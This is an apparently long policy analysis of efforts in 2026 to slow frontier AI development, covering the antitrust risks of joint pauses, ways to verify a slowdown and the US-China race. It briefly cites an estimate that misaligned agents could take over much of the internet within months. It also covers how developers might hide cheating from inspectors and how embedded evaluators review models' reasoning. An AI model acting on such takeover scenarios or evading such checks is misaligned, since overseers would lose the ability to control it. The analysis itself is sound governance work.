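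The time gained from the proposed wait of 60 to 90 days depends on how often developers finish new models. If each day of waiting delayed the next model by a full day, it would take four to six models to gain a year, or 26 with the 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted for itself. The real gain would probably be smaller, because researchers can keep working with older models while they wait.

Anthropic describes its own wait, postponed pre-training and use of embedded evaluators as first steps towards the framework, which it hopes to formalise over time. Amodei also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. As with the similar promise in OpenAI's charter, the company making the promise decides whether the condition is met.

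OpenAI has partly followed Anthropic. In mid-November, before Amodei's second essay, it announced agreements with embedded assessors, so the two companies now agree in practice on giving outsiders access. Assessors can find problems that delay a release, but admitting them does not set a minimum wait between models.

Three proposals in Congress would go further than the accord. According to *The strongest AI bills yet*, published in December by the news outlet Transformer, all three would create a regulator within the Commerce Department that could evaluate frontier models and block dangerous ones. They would leave stronger state laws in force.

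| Proposal | Backing | Main differences |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | A discussion draft with one Republican backer | Government evaluators inside companies, liability when a model's unintended actions harm others, and a power to limit how fast capabilities grow |

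Approval before release would not necessarily slow the race, because a developer can use an unreleased model to build its successor. The SAFE AI Act addresses speed directly, but most of its measures would start 18 months after passage, or in about June 2028 if Congress passed it immediately. In September, Amodei estimated that a misaligned group of agents might be able to take over much of the internet in 6 to 12 months, or between March and September 2027.

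None of the three is law, and the president has opposed federal legislation on AI. The public is more open to slowing down. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports a September Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 55 percent of respondents said it would be good to slow AI development and 73 percent worried that companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. A campaign called Team Human has started demanding an international agreement to slow AI. Some companies also want binding rules. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release, and for a debate about whether to put the most dangerous capabilities off limits.

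### Who gains from going slower?

When established companies ask for rules, critics often suspect regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation to suit itself. Amodei acknowledges that people have accused Anthropic of this. The leaders of AI companies have influence in Washington. Greg Brockman, who signed the accord for OpenAI, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political fund aligned with Trump. The donation may not have affected the accord, but the companies could easily accept its terms.

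Whether a speed limit protects the leading companies depends on which companies it covers. Suppose the leader scores 100 on some measure of capability and a smaller rival scores 90. If the law limits only the most capable developer to 5 points a year, a rival improving by 20 points a year will catch up in eight months. If the same limit applies to both, the leader can keep its 10-point advantage for as long as the law lasts. The leader might lobby for the second version and call it a safety measure. It could also sincerely argue that the first version would only replace one dangerous company with another.

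Audits can also favour large companies, because small developers have less revenue to pay for them. Desai wants requirements that match the risk, since smaller firms would otherwise remain outside the system. A law that covered only frontier models would avoid much of this problem, because few small companies can afford to train them.

The timing of the share offerings has also made people suspicious, because a warning that AI may soon build itself also advertises the company that makes the AI. Anthropic published its June report in the month it filed for its offering, and announced its delay in pre-training 11 days after its shares began trading, when it already had investors' money. But AI shares fell in the week of September's calls for restraint, so if the calls were meant to raise share prices, they failed. Altman postponed OpenAI's offering until the company could "make confident safety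 decisions", although OpenAI was reportedly also seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. Anthropic's prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but this is weak evidence of sincerity because companies have a legal reason to disclose serious risks to investors.

Sacks challenged the companies to slow down without waiting for the government if they think they are going too fast. He has a point, since nothing stops a company from delaying its own model, and a costly delay would show its rivals that it was serious. Schulman made a friendlier version of the same suggestion when he asked companies to start designing tools for pacing themselves.

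The reply to Sacks's challenge is that a company achieves much less by slowing down alone. In Gan's model, one lab that cuts its research almost to nothing reduces risk about a quarter as much as a common rule would. The company may also lose the revenue and influence it needs to affect what happens next. Sacks's challenge would be stronger if he also supported rules to bind the companies' rivals. But he was reportedly among those who objected to the longer government review in the spring, and he treated the accord as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. Anthropic's actions in November suggest that a company can take a small step alone and also call for a law that requires everybody to take a larger one.

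Slowing down would also delay what AI could do for people, a concern Amodei takes seriously. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and he thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

A rough calculation shows how many deaths pacing might cause. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent half of those deaths, and pacing delays this by a year, 30 million more people would die, or about 0.4 percent of the people now alive. Someone who counts only people now alive and weighs each death equally should accept the delay if it lowers the chance of everyone dying by more than about 0.4 percentage points. The threshold is higher if most of the danger comes from smaller disasters, and lower if cures would arrive late anyway because clinical trials take years. Critics who think the risk of extinction is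 negligible will reject the delay. People who accept even the lower estimates in the surveys of AI researchers should accept it if they believe a year of safety work would remove a small part of the risk.

### Has anyone slowed down?

Several developers delayed something in 2026, but not always by choice.

| When | What was delayed | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| June | Public access to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models | The US government, using export controls |
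| Until July | Broad release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 | OpenAI, at the government's request |
| July | Training at OpenAI after the break-in | OpenAI |
| From September | Release of Astra, pending stronger safeguards | OpenAI |
| November to January at the earliest | Pre-training of Anthropic's next model | Anthropic |

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the use of export controls against Anthropic unprecedented. It doubts that OpenAI's cooperation over GPT-5.6 was entirely voluntary, because OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. It reports that the government cleared the model for a broad launch on 8 July. Both delays show that a government can quickly hold back a release without a new law. They did not necessarily slow research, since a company can keep working on its next model while it waits for permission to release the last one.

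None of the five delays was part of a joint slowdown. Anthropic's postponement is the clearest case of a developer choosing to slow the development of a more capable model for the sake of pacing, and it had no agreement that its rivals would do the same. OpenAI's pause in July interrupted training, but it was a response to an accident.

Developers kept releasing new models after the calls for restraint in September. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, five months after Fable 5, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra the same month. METR's estimates suggest that progress accelerated during the year.

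Release dates lag behind the pace of development, because a model that comes out in November began training well before then. They also cannot show what companies would have released if nobody had called for a slower pace. Anthropic's postponed training run cannot affect its releases until 2027. Even then, a gap between models will be hard to interpret, because the company could use the same chips in the meantime to improve its existing models.

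## What an agreement needs: lawful coordination and verification

Developers that want to slow down together face two practical obstacles. An agreement between competitors to delay their products may be illegal in the United States, and each company would need a way to check that the others were keeping to it.

### Why a joint pause could be illegal

Suppose two AI companies each plan to release a better model in January, then agree to wait until July. Neither loses customers to the other, but their subscribers pay the same price for six more months of the older models. Congress passed the Sherman Act in 1890 to prevent deals that harm customers in this way. Section 1 bans agreements that restrain trade, so a company that decides on its own to wait does not break it.

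Courts usually judge agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. But they treat a few kinds of agreement, such as fixing prices or limiting output, as illegal "per se", and accept no justification for them because they are so likely to do harm. Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a coordinated pause looks like a limit on output, since competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products. If a court saw it that way, the companies' good motives would make no difference.

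A court might still choose the rule of reason. In 1984 the Supreme Court declined to automatically condemn a college sports association's limits on televised football, because teams have to agree on some rules to play at all, though the association still lost the case. Courts also hesitate to apply the automatic rule to arrangements they have little experience with, and they have never ruled on an AI pause.

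Even under the rule of reason, safety may not be an acceptable defence. In a 1978 case, a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous construction. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault" on the policy of the Sherman Act. Congress had decided that competition was good for the country, so the engineers could not defend the ban by arguing that competition was bad for engineering. AI developers who say that racing makes them careless are making much the same argument. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with them because an AI catastrophe would mostly harm people who never bought anything from the companies. This externality makes the race dangerous, but judges have little practice weighing it in competition cases.

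Most other cooperation on safety is less risky. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that joint testing and sharing accident reports would probably survive a legal challenge. Telling a rival about planned release dates or prices is riskier, because companies can use such information to avoid competing.

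The same paper finds a possible problem in OpenAI's charter. If OpenAI only stopped competing with a careful rival, that could count as its own decision. But the charter also promises to assist the rival. That presumably requires the rival's consent, so a court might consider the arrangement an illegal agreement to restrict output.

### The first lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei called for a slower pace, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly, at the expense of paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). They want a court order to stop the alleged agreement and damages of three times what customers lost.

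The plaintiffs have no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that they treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other leaders' public replies as acceptance. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow waiver from competition law. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for one. The day after that, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs argue that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead anyway.

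Publicly supporting a slower pace is very different from agreeing on a limit, and Amodei's essay did not propose a specific limit. The companies also kept releasing new models, which makes it harder to show that customers lost anything. But the plaintiffs do not claim that the safety concerns are fake, and they would not need to if a court applied the automatic rule.

The case also shows why informal reassurance from the government may not satisfy a company's lawyers. Consumers and state attorneys general can sue even if federal officials approve of a plan, and a company could spend years in court even if it wins.

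### Pledges that depend on rivals

In a passage Felstead quotes from its June report on recursive self-improvement, Anthropic said it expected to "slow down or temporarily pause" if its rivals at the frontier "also did so in a verifiable manner". It thought a meaningful pause would need several well-resourced developers, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions. They would also have to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides.

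In theory, such a pledge can change the game even if only one side makes it. In the prisoner's dilemma at the start, two careful developers get 3 each and two hurried ones get 2 each. If B is sure that A will copy whatever B does, B can no longer get 4 by hurrying alone. B must choose between 3 for taking care and 2 for hurrying, so B takes care.

An agreement to slow down requires that A can see what B is doing, and that B believes A won't hurry once B has slowed down, even though A could then get a payoff of 4. Nobody has agreed on how to verify a slowdown, so rivals cannot yet slow down "in a verifiable manner", and Anthropic's pledge has not required anything of it so far. The pledge's wording also gives B limited reassurance that A won't hurry, because Anthropic says what it expects to do, which is a weaker promise than saying what it will do.

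Two conditional pledges can also leave both developers waiting. If A and B each promise to slow down once the other does, they keep their promises if both slow down, but also if neither does. One of them has to go first, or both have to slow down in response to the same event.

### Letting a failed test start the pause

In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed an event of this kind, a failed safety test. Felstead sets out their scheme, called coordinated pausing, in five steps:

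1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and improving it. The developer also stops work on similar models and does not publish related research.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and stop work on similar models too.
4. Researchers study the dangerous capability and put precautions in place.
5. Work resumes once the precautions meet agreed safety thresholds.

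The third step protects a developer that tests honestly. Suppose the leader is three months ahead when its model fails a test, and the precautions take four months. If only the leader stops, its rival will be one month ahead by the time the precautions are finished. If both stop at once, the leader keeps its three-month lead. But if the rival has to stop only when its own models become as capable as the leader's, it can use the first three months to catch up. The leader's protection therefore depends heavily on what counts as a similar model.

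The scheme also needs clear test results. If the results were as ambiguous as those from Anthropic's biological tests, developers would disagree about whether to stop and when to restart. A developer that expects to fail also has a reason to choose easy tests.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, which differ in who can hold a developer to the pause. The legal assessments here are Felstead's.

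| Version | What holds developers to it | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | A contract between the developers | High, because it looks like an agreement to limit output |
| Mutual auditor | Each developer's separate contract with the same auditor | Somewhere between, because one company's failed test still stops another's work |
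| Pausing requirement | A law or regulation | None, because the companies are obeying the law |

The private agreements most likely to hold also carry the most legal risk. A contract with notification duties, inspections and penalties gives each developer a reason to trust the others, but it would also be strong evidence for anyone trying to prove that competitors had agreed to limit output.

The mutual auditor may be the most practical of the private versions. Using an independent auditor with fixed tests would leave the companies little room to disguise an ordinary cartel as a safety measure, and that would help them argue for the rule of reason. METR already has evaluators inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. If both companies' contracts required them to stop when METR reported a dangerous model at either one, the arrangement would be close to what Alaga and Schuett proposed.

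### Making coordination lawful

The government could reduce the legal risk by issuing guidance, passing an exemption or ordering the slowdown itself. None of these was in place by mid-November 2026.

Antitrust guidance would be the quickest option. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2000 and withdrew them in December 2024. The agencies are now updating them, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), and Felstead reports that several submissions asked them to protect work on AI safety. Restoring the old text would not help much. It presumed that a collaboration was lawful if the companies together had no more than 20 percent of the market, or if at least three independent research efforts could substitute for theirs. A pause is useful only if nearly every frontier developer joins, so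 it would fail both tests.

A company can also describe a specific plan to the Justice Department and ask whether the department would sue. The department can reply that it does not currently intend to sue, that it will sue, or that it declines to say. As of 2025, no frontier developer seemed to have asked about a safety plan. Felstead suggests that companies may fear a refusal to say, which could attract an investigation without settling anything. Even after a favourable reply, the department could change its mind, and private plaintiffs could still sue.

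Congress could give stronger protection. A 1993 law guarantees the rule of reason for joint research ventures, and limits liability to actual rather than treble damages for those that notify the government. But the law leaves out agreements that restrict the marketing or distribution of products, so it probably wouldn't cover a pause. Felstead proposes a narrow exception for pauses that respond to a specific danger, have a time limit and are open to review. The Law Reform Institute, which drafts model legislation, has proposed exempting companies that exchange information or assistance to reduce the risks of frontier models. Its May 2025 draft would clearly protect a warning to a rival about a dangerous capability, but it is less clear whether it would protect a promise to stop work.

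Earlier in 2026, senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*), but Congress had not enacted one when the consumers sued in September. The administration has little enthusiasm for the idea. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for both regulation and an exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The administration later said the companies want to keep competitors out, according to the title of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse.

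In November, for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a panel of independent competition specialists considered whether AI companies need special protection to slow down together. Almost none wanted Congress to write an exemption either, but most saw some value in guidance from the agencies. One pointed to a long history of industries using safety to justify standards that reduce competition. Another, citing the engineers' case, argued that the agencies have neither the power nor the expertise to trade competition against safety.

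The third remedy is for the government to require a slowdown, which would largely remove the legal problem because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. American companies may also lobby together for such a law, even one that would reduce competition. Under the Defense Production Act, the president can instead approve voluntary agreements between companies if the agreements help with national defence. Participants then have a defence against competition lawsuits. Felstead mentions this route but leaves its use for AI to later research. In the summer, officials delayed releases by Anthropic and OpenAI without any agreement between the two companies.

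It is uncertain how much competition law keeps companies from coordinating on safety. The lawyer Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate over an antitrust waiver suggests. Competition law does not stop a developer from delaying its own model, and it seldom prevents one from sharing safety research. But it is a serious obstacle to a binding agreement between rivals to stop development, the kind of agreement that would do most to slow a race.

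### How quickly someone has to catch a cheat

If a joint slowdown became lawful, each developer would still have to decide whether to keep to it. Suppose cheating gains a developer 3 units a month until its rivals find out. The agreement then breaks down, and the developer loses 1 unit a month forever. The developer values each month's gains and losses at 95 percent of the previous month's.

If the developer cheats for *T* months, its gains are worth 60 × (1 − 0.95^*T*) today, and its later losses are worth 20 × 0.95^*T*. The two are equal when 0.95^*T* is 0.75, which happens after about 5.6 months.

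| Rivals find out after | Gain from cheating | Later loss | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 8.6 | 17.1 | −8.6 |
| 5 months | 13.6 | 15.5 | −1.9 |
| 6 months | 15.9 | 14.7 | +1.2 |
| 12 months | 27.6 | 10.8 | +16.8 |

So this agreement can hold if inspectors reliably catch cheating within five months, but six months is too long. If the developer lost 2 units a month from the breakdown instead of 1, inspectors would have almost ten months. If it gained 6 units a month from cheating instead of 3, they would have only three. They would also have about three months if the developer cared less about the future and valued each month at 90 percent of the one before.

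These numbers are invented, and they assume that the race continues after the cheating is discovered. If a few months of secret work could win the race, the threat of a later breakdown would not deter anyone. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's paper face a similar problem when they can hide models until release.

### What inspectors would have to see

An agreement to slow down could limit several things, and some are much easier to observe than others.

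| What the agreement limits | What would give a cheat away | How a cheat could hide it |
|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | Thousands of chips working together for weeks | Describe the work as serving customers |
| Computing power for research | Records of what each group of chips is doing | Run many small experiments that look like ordinary work |
| Unreleased models | Access to the company's internal systems | Keep the best model on a system that inspectors don't know about |
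| Better training methods | Models that improve faster than their computing power explains | Keep the idea to a few people |

Inspectors could start with records of who bought which chips. Only a few companies make the most advanced ones, so a register of sales would show roughly how much computing power each developer has. It would miss smuggled chips and those that a developer rents under another company's name. Inspectors could then visit data centres, count the chips and compare the total with the register.

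Hiding a small number of chips matters more for research than for large training runs. Suppose a training run needs 100,000 chips for 90 days, and a developer hides 3,000 chips from inspectors. The hidden chips would need more than eight years to complete that run. But if a research experiment needs 300 chips for a week, the hidden chips could run ten experiments at a time, or about 520 a year. Gan's common rule would cut research to a tiny fraction of computing power, so an inspector enforcing it would have to find experiments of this size.

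Limits on computing power also become less effective as training methods improve. If better methods halve the computing power needed for a given result each year, a fixed limit allows the equivalent of four times as much computing power after two years. Capabilities could continue to rise even if an inspector found every chip within the rules. An agreement meant to limit capabilities therefore needs tests of the models as well as a count of chips.

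Features built into chips could let inspectors check where a chip is and what it is doing. To check a location, a trusted server sends a coded question that only that chip can answer, and measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server. The Chip Security Act, as first introduced in 2025, would require a way of verifying the location of advanced chips that American companies export. In July 2026 Congress was expected to consider it as part of the Senate's defence bill, according to press coverage republished by the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026).

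Checking what a chip is doing is harder. A developer could save copies of a model at regular intervals during training, along with a record of the data used between them. An inspector would then pick some intervals at random and repeat the training to see whether it produces the same model. If the developer falsified 5 percent of the intervals and the inspector checked 50 of them, the chance of catching at least one would be about 92 percent. The inspector would need somewhere secure to do this, because the saved copies are among the company's most valuable secrets. The method also covers only training that the developer declares, so it would miss a separate run on hidden chips.

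Hardware features have to work even when a well-funded owner with physical access to the chip tries to defeat them. They also don't cover the many chips already in use without them, unless a software update can add a weaker version.

### Evaluators inside the companies

People inside a company can see unreleased models and new methods that a count of chips would miss. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. When METR reviewed Anthropic's account of the risks of automated research, it could use five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

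In both cases METR depended largely on what the companies chose to provide. An evaluator who works alongside employees for months is more likely to learn of a project the company did not disclose. This is why Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step in making any promise about pace verifiable. He compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic set out its terms in October 2026 in *An update on independent evaluators*, and OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

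| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Six METR staff, plus other evaluators with less access | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Like an employee's, for the METR staff | Within a scope agreed with each organisation |
| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports. Its other evaluators have more limited rights to publish. | Each organisation publishes independently |
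| What the company can hold back | It can require narrow redactions | It can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

Anthropic gives one organisation, METR, broad access, while OpenAI gives four organisations access to agreed parts of its work. METR's staff at Anthropic seem more likely to find something unexpected. Four organisations with different skills may understand more of what they see, and a company would find it harder to influence all of them.

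Publication delays could matter a great deal for a pacing agreement. If an evaluator noticed cheating after four months and publication took another two, rivals would learn of it after six, by which time cheating would have been worthwhile in the example above. Redactions may also mean that rivals have to accept an evaluator's conclusion without seeing the evidence, as with METR's October assessment of Anthropic. An agreement could deal with both problems by having evaluators immediately tell every participant whether a company was within its limits, and report the details later. This would also avoid giving rivals information about future products that competition law discourages them from sharing.

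These arrangements don't yet verify a slowdown, because the companies have not agreed on one. The evaluators also work there by the companies' consent. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal for a federal law, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would require every frontier developer to use at least one qualified independent evaluator. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI's own proposal, published eight days before Anthropic's, explained how federal law would override state law in far more detail than how to measure models, where to set danger thresholds or which institutions would do the assessing. A pacing agreement would need to settle those last three questions.

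### Employees who speak up

Employees are the only people likely to know about a secret project that uses unregistered chips at an undeclared site. If 200 people know about the project and each independently has a 1 percent chance of reporting it within a year, the chance that at least one does is about 87 percent. If only 20 know, the chance is about 18 percent.

The Soviet biological weapons programme had a huge staff, yet its scale stayed secret for years, which is a reason not to rely on such numbers. Workers in a free country risk far less by speaking up, although they may still lose their jobs and valuable shares. A 2025 California law protects employees of frontier developers who report catastrophic risks, but a company could break a private agreement on pace without creating a danger that the law covers. As AI agents take over more research, a secret project will also need fewer people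 who might report it.

### Combining imperfect checks

Since every method misses something, an agreement would probably have to use several. The earlier example can show how likely they must be to detect cheating in order to deter it. Suppose cheating still gains 3 units a month, but rivals have the same chance of discovering it at the end of each month. A cheat who is discovered loses 19 units at that month's values, because the loss of 1 unit a month begins in the following month. Cheating is therefore worthwhile if the monthly chance of discovery is below 3/19, or about 16 percent.

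If chip records, embedded evaluators and employees each have a 6 percent chance of exposing a cheat in a given month, all three together have a chance of about 17 percent. That is just enough that a developer would expect to lose more than it gained by cheating. One method alone would not be enough, and neither would any two together, which have a chance of about 12 percent.

That calculation assumes that the methods fail independently. A developer that moved a small team and unregistered chips to a secret site could evade both the chip records and the evaluators, leaving only the 6 percent chance that an employee would speak up. Money spent on finding undeclared sites could then deter cheating more than closer monitoring of the sites that inspectors already visit.

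## The United States and China as rival sponsors

The most common objection to slowing down is that Chinese developers could carry on even if American developers found a lawful way to slow down and check on one another. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised it on 8 September 2026, four days before Amodei called for a slower pace: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He added that if China pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

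Bessent predicted that China will hurry whatever happens, and he judged that falling behind would be the worst outcome. If he is right on both counts, the United States should hurry too, even in the stag hunt described near the start. But if uncontrolled AI would ruin both countries whoever built it, the certainty that China will hurry is a weaker reason for the United States to do the same.

President Trump gives almost the opposite reason for the same policy. On 26 September he said that people who wanted to put brakes on AI were trying to stop American progress "because we're leading China by a lot" (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026). Three days later he promised never to stifle AI and again said the country was far ahead (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives*, 2026). If the risk of China overtaking the United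 States and a large American lead are both reasons not to slow down, then no measurement of the lead would change the policy.

Amodei thinks democracies can slow down, but only by as much as they are ahead. In an essay in January, he argued that they must move fast enough to outpace autocracies and carefully enough to avoid catastrophe, and he favoured controls on exporting chips to China, according to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes*. On this view, chip controls would extend the democracies' lead and so give them more time for caution.

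### How far ahead is the United States?

Most public estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones. The best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American, so the comparison roughly measures the gap between the countries.

In December 2026, Raschka estimated that the best Chinese open model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. Epoch AI finds an average gap of four months since January on its own index, or 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. According to *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which tracks 324 open models, the gap shrank from almost ten months when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 to between 2 and 3.5 months by the middle of 2026.

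The estimated gap depends heavily on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on LessWrong, uses 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, intentionally or not, so the private tests are probably a better guide. Barry's estimate for cybersecurity, mentioned above, was six to seven months.

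All these figures leave out models that nobody outside the company that built them can use. In September OpenAI revealed that an unreleased model, more powerful than the one it had just launched, had solved one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Chinese companies may be holding models back too. Release dates can also change the measured gap even when abilities stay the same. If an American company spends three extra months testing a finished model and its Chinese rival releases its own immediately, the gap looks three months shorter than it is.

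The American lead looks longer when measured by computing power. Anthropic calls computing power the most important ingredient of frontier AI, and says democracies have far more of it than China. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from an estimate that the United States has ten times as much. If computing power doubles every six months, as in Gan's model, a tenfold increase takes about 20 months. China may be less than 20 months behind in ability, because American companies use many of their chips to serve customers and divide the rest among several competing projects.

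The short gap may also depend partly on copying. A developer can train its model on the answers of a better one, a method called distillation, which is much cheaper than discovering how to produce those answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude through thousands of fraudulent accounts. Nobody has published a good estimate of how far behind these companies would be without distillation. A developer that depends on copying will find it easier to stay close to the leader than to overtake it, and will have less to copy if the leader slows down.

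### What a 12-month slowdown would do

The table shows who would be ahead if American developers all slowed down enough to reach each new level of ability 12 months later than they otherwise would. The last column assumes that this also delays Chinese developers by six months, because they would have less to copy.

| American lead now | If China loses no time | If China loses six months |
|---|---|---|
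| 3 months | China ahead by 9 months | China ahead by 3 months |
| 6 months | China ahead by 6 months | Level |
| 18 months | United States ahead by 6 months | United States ahead by 12 months |

This is only arithmetic, but it shows why people who agree about the danger can disagree about slowing down. They will look at the first two rows if they trust the benchmarks, or the third if they trust chip counts. The last column probably overstates China's position in the first row, since a developer that has caught up has nothing left to copy.

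With a lead of three months, Amodei's rule doesn't allow the extra year or two he wanted pacing to give alignment research. Even the legal waits he proposed in November could use up that lead within two models. So his plan needs either chip controls to lengthen the lead or China to slow down as well.

The objection is much weaker against measures short of a pause. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the ones safety advocates ask for would reduce the United States' advantage over China by perhaps 1 or 2 percent. A 2 percent reduction would turn a tenfold advantage in computing power into a 9.8-fold one. It adds that most people who want a full pause want China to pause at the same time. Bessent's argument therefore counts against the United States stopping alone, which few people propose, but gives little reason to oppose audits or testing.

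### What Chinese leaders and developers have done

Xi Jinping has called for AI safety in general terms. At the White House in September, he said that people could and should ensure that AI's development is "always under human control", according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). In November he told Trump that their countries should coordinate to guard against AI's security risks, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), by China's state news agency, Xinhua. He did not offer to slow AI development in either remark, or rule out doing so.

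Earlier Chinese documents support the same conclusion. A national framework for AI safety, first issued in 2024, lists loss of human control as a possible danger. In July 2025 the government proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI, to be based in Shanghai. A month later its AI Plus plan set targets of more than 70 percent adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. These targets fit the evidence, cited by RAND's researchers, that Beijing cares more about spreading AI through the economy than about building the most advanced model.

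Some Chinese companies are more ambitious. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that his company's goal is AGI, and in 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, named superintelligence as his goal. Both companies were among the 17 Chinese companies that signed commitments in December 2024 to test their models and manage the risks. Like the White House accord, these commitments do not limit how fast the companies develop AI.

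These companies' releases are harder to reconcile with Xi's words, because nobody can withdraw an open-weight model as good at hacking as Moonshot's. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, describes Beijing as using open models to court the rest of the world. A limit on what developers may publish would therefore hurt China more than the United States, whose best models are closed.

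Chinese analysts have their own version of Bessent's doubt. In a June analysis of Anthropic's call for a conditional pause, analysts at Fudan University pointed out that the Pentagon had just agreed with eight American companies to put their AI on classified networks. This makes it harder for outsiders to see what the leading developers are doing. The analysts also argued that AI changes every few weeks or months, so developers could release several generations of models while diplomats negotiated a pause. Fudan's analysts don't speak for the Chinese government, but an official in Beijing could easily argue that China can't pause because the Americans won't. *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (PBS News, 2026) says that each country sees the other as the problem.

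### When talk of a race helps to start one

Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in 2018 that describing AI development as a race could be dangerous even if nobody was racing yet. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, they argued that such talk encourages developers to cut corners on safety and makes it harder for rivals to discuss the risks they share. They wanted leaders to describe AI as a technology countries could develop for everyone's benefit.

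The stag hunt shows how this could happen. Each side should take care if it thinks there is more than a 50 percent chance that the other will. Suppose both put the chance at 60 percent, and then each hears the other's leaders promise to win. If their estimates fall to 40 percent, both will hurry, even though the technology and the prize are unchanged. Each will then take the other's haste as proof that its own fears were justified. The missile gap followed a similar course, partly because of Khrushchev's boasts.

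Political rhetoric about China cannot fully explain the competition, though, because American companies also compete hard with one another for customers and investors who would exist without it. It is also hard to tell how much of the rhetoric causes competition rather than merely describing it. The warning about such rhetoric applies best to governments, which know less about each other's intentions than companies know about each other's products.

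### Winning first

One strategy is to stay ahead of China and use the lead for safety. In its essay on American leadership in 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies should lead in AI because whoever leads can shape the rules and norms for its use. It adds that democracies already have more computing power, so their main task is to avoid helping the Chinese Communist Party catch up. The lead could serve safety because a country comfortably ahead could test its models properly, or wait for alignment research, without much fear of being overtaken.

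The main objection is that a country may never use its lead to slow down. Trump believes that the United States is far ahead, and treats this as a reason to keep going. The Manhattan Project also continued after its rival had dropped out.

A country's lead can also be larger than any one company's lead over its domestic rivals. Suppose the best American developer is six months ahead of China but only one month ahead of another American developer. If it waits six months, China won't have passed it, but the other American developer will have. To use the country's lead to slow down, the American companies would have to do so together, which brings back all the legal and practical problems of domestic coordination.

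### Threatening sabotage

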